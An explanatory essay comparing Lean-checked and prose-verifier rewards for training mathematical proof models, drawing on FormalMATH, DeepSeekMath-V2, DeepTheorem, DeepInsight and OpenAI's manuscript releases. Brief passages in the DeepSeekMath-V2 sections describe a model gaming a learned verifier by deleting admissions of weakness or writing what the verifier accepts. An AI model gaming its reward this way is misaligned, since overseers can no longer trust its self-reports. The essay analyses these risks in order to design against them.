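In *FormalMATH*, Yu and colleagues ran a similar test on 425 problems with both versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 under three conditions. The provers wrote Lean alone, wrote Lean mixed with their own informal reasoning, or worked with a written solution as guidance. Each version had up to 3,200 attempts per problem.

| Version | Lean alone | Own reasoning | Written solution as guidance |
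|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 49.8% | 51.7% | 51.2% |

Yu and colleagues describe the result as an inverse relationship between written guidance and success. That description fits only the comparison with the prover's own reasoning, where one version scored 1.4 points lower with the guidance (six problems) and the other scored 0.5 points lower (two problems). Both versions did better with a written solution than with no prose.

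Yu and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between prose and Lean's tactics. Their example is the claim that no integers x and y satisfy x³ + y⁴ = 7. The prover's own reasoning considered remainders modulo 13 and led to a valid Lean proof. The attempt with written guidance used remainders modulo 7 and failed. They consider its argument correct in outline but say it left out details that Lean required.

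The written argument is wrong. Its claim that a fourth power can leave only the remainders 0, 1 or 2 on division by 7 is false, since 3⁴ = 81 leaves 4. Its claim that x³ + y⁴ can never equal 7 modulo 7 is also false, since both leave remainder 0 when x and y are multiples of 7. Remainders modulo 7 therefore cannot prove this theorem, however much detail the writer adds.

So Lean correctly rejected the attempt, and a Lean-checked reward would have penalized the flawed plan because the Lean code needed a false claim in it. The argument for transfer relies on such penalties to make prose proofs sounder.

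Both experiments vary the prose given to a model and measure the Lean it produces. The question of rigor is whether training on Lean improves the proofs a model writes in prose. The ability to translate a good written proof into Lean may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that improvement.

The results give a rough idea of how strongly a reward for the Lean proof would depend on the quality of the plan. A correct written proof hardly changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's chance of success, so the dependence there was weak. Writing its own reasoning raised DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's success rate by 3.6 points before reinforcement learning and by 1.9 points afterwards. The drop may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that training with Lean made the prover rely more on its prose. Neither experiment ran the test suggested earlier for whether the reward discourages gaps, which is to delete a justification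 from a sound plan.

### Taking Lean out of the training

The clearest evidence would come from comparing a general model trained on both ordinary mathematics and Lean proofs with a copy trained without the Lean proofs. Leanabell-Prover-V2 and the study by Kim and Yun instead compare ways of using Lean's verdict in training models that already specialize in Lean.

Instead of the Lean problems, the copy would try to prove the same theorems in prose, with a model judge assigning the reward, as in the control described earlier. The Lean problems should also make up a substantial share of the mixture, because a small share might have no visible effect even if skills do transfer from Lean to prose.

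A less conclusive experiment would take much less work. One of the two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 had an extra stage of reinforcement learning with Lean's verdicts, and both can write informal reasoning alongside their Lean code. Yu and colleagues have already run them on the same 425 problems. Graders could remove the code, mix the informal reasoning from the two versions, and count the gaps and false claims without knowing which version wrote each passage. They would have to include failed attempts, because the accepted ones exclude any plan that Lean showed to be unworkable.

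This comparison would still cover only small models from 2024, whose reasoning accompanies code and may omit what the code makes obvious. It would also lack a copy trained with a different reward. If the trained version had fewer false claims but just as many gaps, the result would match the prediction from the theory of Lean-checked rewards. If both counts stayed the same, the reward probably had little effect on the prose, at least in a model that writes prose mainly to prepare a Lean proof.

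## Training reports of models that write proofs in prose

Models can learn to write better proofs from rewards that don't involve Lean. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported training a model with a verifier of prose proofs, and experts scored the model's proofs at gold-medal level on two olympiads. Only improvements beyond what such training achieves should be attributed to Lean.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: rewards from a verifier that reads the proof

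Zhihong Shao and colleagues report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and then judge them valid. To train a better verifier, they collected 17,503 competition problems, had an existing DeepSeek model write and repeatedly revise proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete proof with every step justified scores 1, one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a critical gap scores 0. A proof that cites a result from a paper must also prove that result.

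For each proof, the verifier lists faults and gives a score. Its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the mathematicians' score. With this reward alone, a verifier that gives a bad proof the right score earns full marks even if the faults it lists do not exist. Mathematicians therefore scored the verifier's analyses as well, and Shao and colleagues used those scores to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed faults are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and this measurement, so mathematicians would have to check the analyses to confirm the gain.

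The proof writer has to produce a proof and then assess it on the same scale. If both parts are in the right format, its reward is

R = 0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gives itself, and m is the rating of the self-assessment. A proof with a fatal flaw earns up to 0.24 if the self-assessment identifies the flaw and 0 if it rates the proof perfect. A proof whose only fault is an omitted detail earns 0.62 if the self-assessment is accurate and at most 0.50 if it rates the proof perfect. Adding the detail raises the reward to 1. Before this change, the writer tended to rate its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. The second term also makes the writer less likely to delete an admission of weakness to make its proof look more convincing, which is a danger with learned verifiers.

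The 0.5 score matters under GRPO. In the earlier example, half the proofs in the group are sound, a quarter contain a false claim and a quarter have only a gap. A Lean-checked reward gave the proofs with gaps an expected advantage of +0.13. If a perfect verifier instead scores the three kinds 1, 0 and 0.5, the average is 0.625 and the proofs with gaps get an advantage of −0.30, so training discourages them from the start. If the verifier misses more than a third of the proofs with gaps and scores them 1, their expected advantage becomes positive again.

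As the writer improves, its remaining errors get harder to find, so the verifier needs new training data. Shao and colleagues automated the labeling. The verifier analyzes each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a genuine fault, the proof gets a score of 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure.

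This procedure differs from the majority votes that helped so little in Pandit and colleagues' work. If one analysis in five notices a gap, a majority vote passes the proof, but this procedure rejects it after a few confirmed reports. If the analyses' errors are independent, the chance that all 64 miss such a gap is less than one in a million. Writing more analyses does not help catch a gap that the model never recognizes.

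### How well DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs scored

Mathematicians graded the proofs from a very large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each one. It then used the analyses to revise the best proofs, stopping after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (83.3% of the points). On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another (73.8%). On the 2024 Putnam competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

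All three contests had taken place before DeepSeek published the results, and the training problems came from Art of Problem Solving, a website that collects contest problems, so the training data may have included some of the contest problems. DeepSeek's experts also graded the model on the 60 olympiad problems that Luong and colleagues had used to compare other models. It beat Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half and was competitive on the harder half. Luong and colleagues' graders scored the other models, and they may have been stricter or more lenient than DeepSeek's.

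On 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league, DeepSeek's model outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics. This comparison is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs. The model's training reward also came from that verifier, so the model might have learned to write what the verifier accepts.

The human grades show that a reward for prose can produce proofs that experts accept. They don't show how many gaps the reward removed, because the experts did not grade a copy of the model trained on final answers. When the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof, which bears directly on rigor.

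### DeepTheorem: rewarding the verdict

*DeepTheorem* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turned "prove that" problems into problems with a final answer. A language model altered each theorem into statements that either followed from the original or contradicted it. For example, if the original conclusion is x > 1, then x > 0 must also be true and x < 1 must be false. This turned 121,000 theorems into 242,000 statements. The model in training writes a proof or disproof and ends with "proved" or "disproved". It gets a reward of 1 if that word is right and 0 if it is wrong, so random guessing would average 0.5.

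The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5 in three sizes with GRPO and trained other copies to imitate proofs written by OpenAI's o3-mini. GPT-4o graded the trained models' proofs for logical validity, completeness, clarity and a correct conclusion. The table gives averages over three competition test sets, in percent. A verdict counts as right only if the model also judges every variant of the theorem correctly.

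| Model size | Right verdicts: imitation | Right verdicts: GRPO | Proof quality: imitation | Proof quality: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 27.8 | 35.9 | 16.6 | 16.1 |
| 3 billion | 30.0 | 38.5 | 19.3 | 23.6 |
| 7 billion | 32.9 | 47.2 | 25.2 | 34.0 |

In the smallest model, GRPO raised the verdict score by 8 points and lowered the proof quality score by half a point. In the largest, both scores rose, though quality rose less. Part of the rise in quality comes from the scoring method, since a correct conclusion is one of the four things GPT-4o grades.

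A proof that Zhang and colleagues print as a "non-cherry-picked" example shows an error that this reward can miss. P is a polynomial of degree n > 1 with integer coefficients, and Q is the result of applying P to itself k times. The model has to prove or disprove that Q(x) = x has more than n integer solutions. It correctly answers "disproved", but its argument rests on an unproved claim that P has at most n integer preperiodic points "for each iterate". Preperiodic points are those whose values eventually repeat when P is applied repeatedly. The claim is false on its plainest reading. If P(x) = x² − 1, then 0 goes to −1, −1 goes back to 0, and 1 goes to 0, so a polynomial of degree 2 has three such integers. A correct proof would first show that every integer solution of Q(x) = x returns to itself after at most two applications of P.

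The solution earns full reward. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the reward, also missed the error and call the solution a clear and correct disproof.

### DeepInsight: rewarding the text

*Learning to Reason with Insight for Informal Theorem Proving* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepInsight, a method that rewards the text of a proof instead of the verdict. DeepSeek-R1 annotated about 105,000 proofs from DeepTheorem, each with an outline and the main techniques, such as an auxiliary construction or a known theorem. The models first learned by imitation to write the proof, then to write an outline before it, and finally to list the techniques before both.

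Reinforcement learning followed, with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. Logical validity and the choice of techniques each count for 30% of the reward, completeness for 25% and clarity for 15%. The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the reward uses the average of the eleven possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. This makes ties within a group less likely, and GRPO learns nothing from ties.

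DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini both graded the final proofs for validity, completeness and clarity. Averaged over the two judges, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 23.4% after ordinary imitation, 27.1% after the three stages and 36.0% after reinforcement learning. The published scores imply that reinforcement learning added 8.5 points under DeepSeek-R1, which had also supplied the reward, and about 9.4 under o3-mini, which played no part in the reward. This suggests that the gain did not come only from fitting the proofs to DeepSeek-R1's grading, though the two judges may miss some of the same errors.

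Wang and colleagues also had people grade a sample of 160 proofs. The worst group averaged 0.13 from the judge and 0.15 from people, while the best group averaged 0.84 from the judge and 0.79 from people. The judge's scores are therefore more spread out than people's, and would overstate an improvement by about a tenth if the judge had the same bias on both models' proofs. They note that the gap between the judge's and people's scores for the best proofs came from subtle errors. In one of their examples, a solution to a counting problem scored 0.9 even though the judge flagged the missing computation.

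### Lean provers that write prose

Both groups also had their judges score the prose of two of DeepSeek's Lean provers, so the results are a rough test of whether Lean training transfers to prose. The table gives average scores in percent for models with 7 billion parameters. The judges used different scales, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Model | GPT-4o, in DeepTheorem | DeepSeek-R1, in DeepInsight |
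|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.8 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 13.1 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, after reinforcement learning | 14.2 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 17.4 | 24.4 |
| Model trained with DeepTheorem | 34.0 | |
| Model trained with DeepInsight | | 34.3 |

The Lean provers scored about the same as general models of their size. The models trained to write proofs in prose scored 9 to 16 points higher than any of the other four models in their column.

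This comparison is evidence against large transfer from Lean to prose, but it isn't controlled. The provers and the Qwen models started from different pretrained models, so Lean training could have improved the prose proofs of a model that was initially worse at writing them. The provers may also do badly because they were trained so heavily to write Lean.

### What OpenAI discloses

In 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, writing its proofs in prose without tools. Three former medalists graded the proofs independently. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI credited general advances in reinforcement learning and heavy computation at answer time, but did not say how it rewarded the proofs. The OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said the same reinforcement learning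 system helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model for programming contests. Such a general system is unlikely to depend on Lean, though Lean could be one of many sources of reward.

The Decoder also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said of the long proofs a model would write during training, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." He said this shortly before the result, and it is the main argument for some kind of automatic check.

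OpenAI has since turned to research problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at ten of them, and OpenAI acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In August it published results on ten longstanding open problems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model, found the arguments. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI does not describe the rewards used to train it. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no `sorry`, so the formal proofs have no unfinished steps. This doesn't show that the 249 pages of prose, which people helped write, are also complete.

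### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, and each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation on average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many results have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that some without them could contain errors. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt.

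A Lean proof attached to a manuscript establishes the manuscript's theorem if the formal statement has the same meaning. As in the n³ − n example, it does not verify the written argument. A model can find a missing case while writing the Lean proof and handle it there without correcting the manuscript.

The ability to formalize an argument in Lean is weak evidence about which rewards shaped a model or how it learned to write prose. Kung and colleagues' LEAP system, which uses a general-purpose Gemini model with no extra training as a prover, wrote Lean proofs for all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so the prose in these manuscripts may be better than what its model usually writes.

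The first corrections came within a day of the release. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. Those 17 manuscripts are about 2.4% of the release. This is a minimum, since few people can have read much of it by then. A sign error makes a claim false, and an unclear condition often leaves a gap, so a very strong model's prose still contains false claims and gaps.

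About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof at that point. Techno-Science does not say whether these included any results from the corrected manuscripts. A Lean proof would have exposed the sign error only if the proof followed the same calculation.

Mathematicians' published complaints have mostly been about missing information. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that some objected in September, when OpenAI announced more than 100 solved problems without publishing the proofs, and that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the new results. OpenAI plans to improve citations, mathematical exposition and presentation in future releases, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Better exposition would make the proofs easier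 to check, but the plan is not evidence of how many gaps they contain now.

### Coverage, cost and errors compared

A verifier that reads prose can score any written proof, including one in an area that Lean's library does not cover. A Lean-checked reward works only if the system can translate the proof and finish it in Lean. Kung and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2 128 attempts at each of the 12 Putnam problems from 2025, and neither wrote a valid Lean proof. If every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO gets no training signal from that problem.

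Systems that keep working on a proof do much better in Lean. Besides those 12 problems, LEAP solved 56.7% of the Advanced olympiad set, on which the best prose system that Luong and colleagues tested earned 65.7% of the points. ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems in Lean, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2 solved in prose. But a training reward has to score every attempt, and running a search of that size for each one would take a great deal of compute.

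With Lean, most of the computation goes into translating the prose and searching for the proof, which Liu and colleagues estimate takes four to eight times as many model calls as an ordinary verifier. DeepSeek's method first needed mathematicians to label proofs and analyses, and then needed a lot of computation to be confident in a result. For a single problem, the first round of its search takes 64 analyses of each of 64 proofs, or 4,096 in total. Each later round produces up to 512 revised proofs, which would need up to 32,768 more analyses at the same rate. This search is for answering hard problems. During training, the reward formula needs only a score for the proof and a rating of the self-assessment.

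The two methods also miss different errors. A Lean-checked reward is better at catching false claims, such as a wrong coefficient, but a prover can fill gaps that a prose verifier would penalize. The DeepTheorem reward is weaker than both because it accepts any argument that ends in the right verdict.

The audit by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggests that labels from Lean mark some sound proofs as wrong. Prose verifiers can also reject sound proofs because they report faults that don't exist, which is why DeepSeek needed a meta-verifier.

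JURY-RL comes closest to a direct comparison of Lean and a model judge, although it concerns final answers. Lean was the stricter check there, but the model judge could be stricter about gaps in written proofs.
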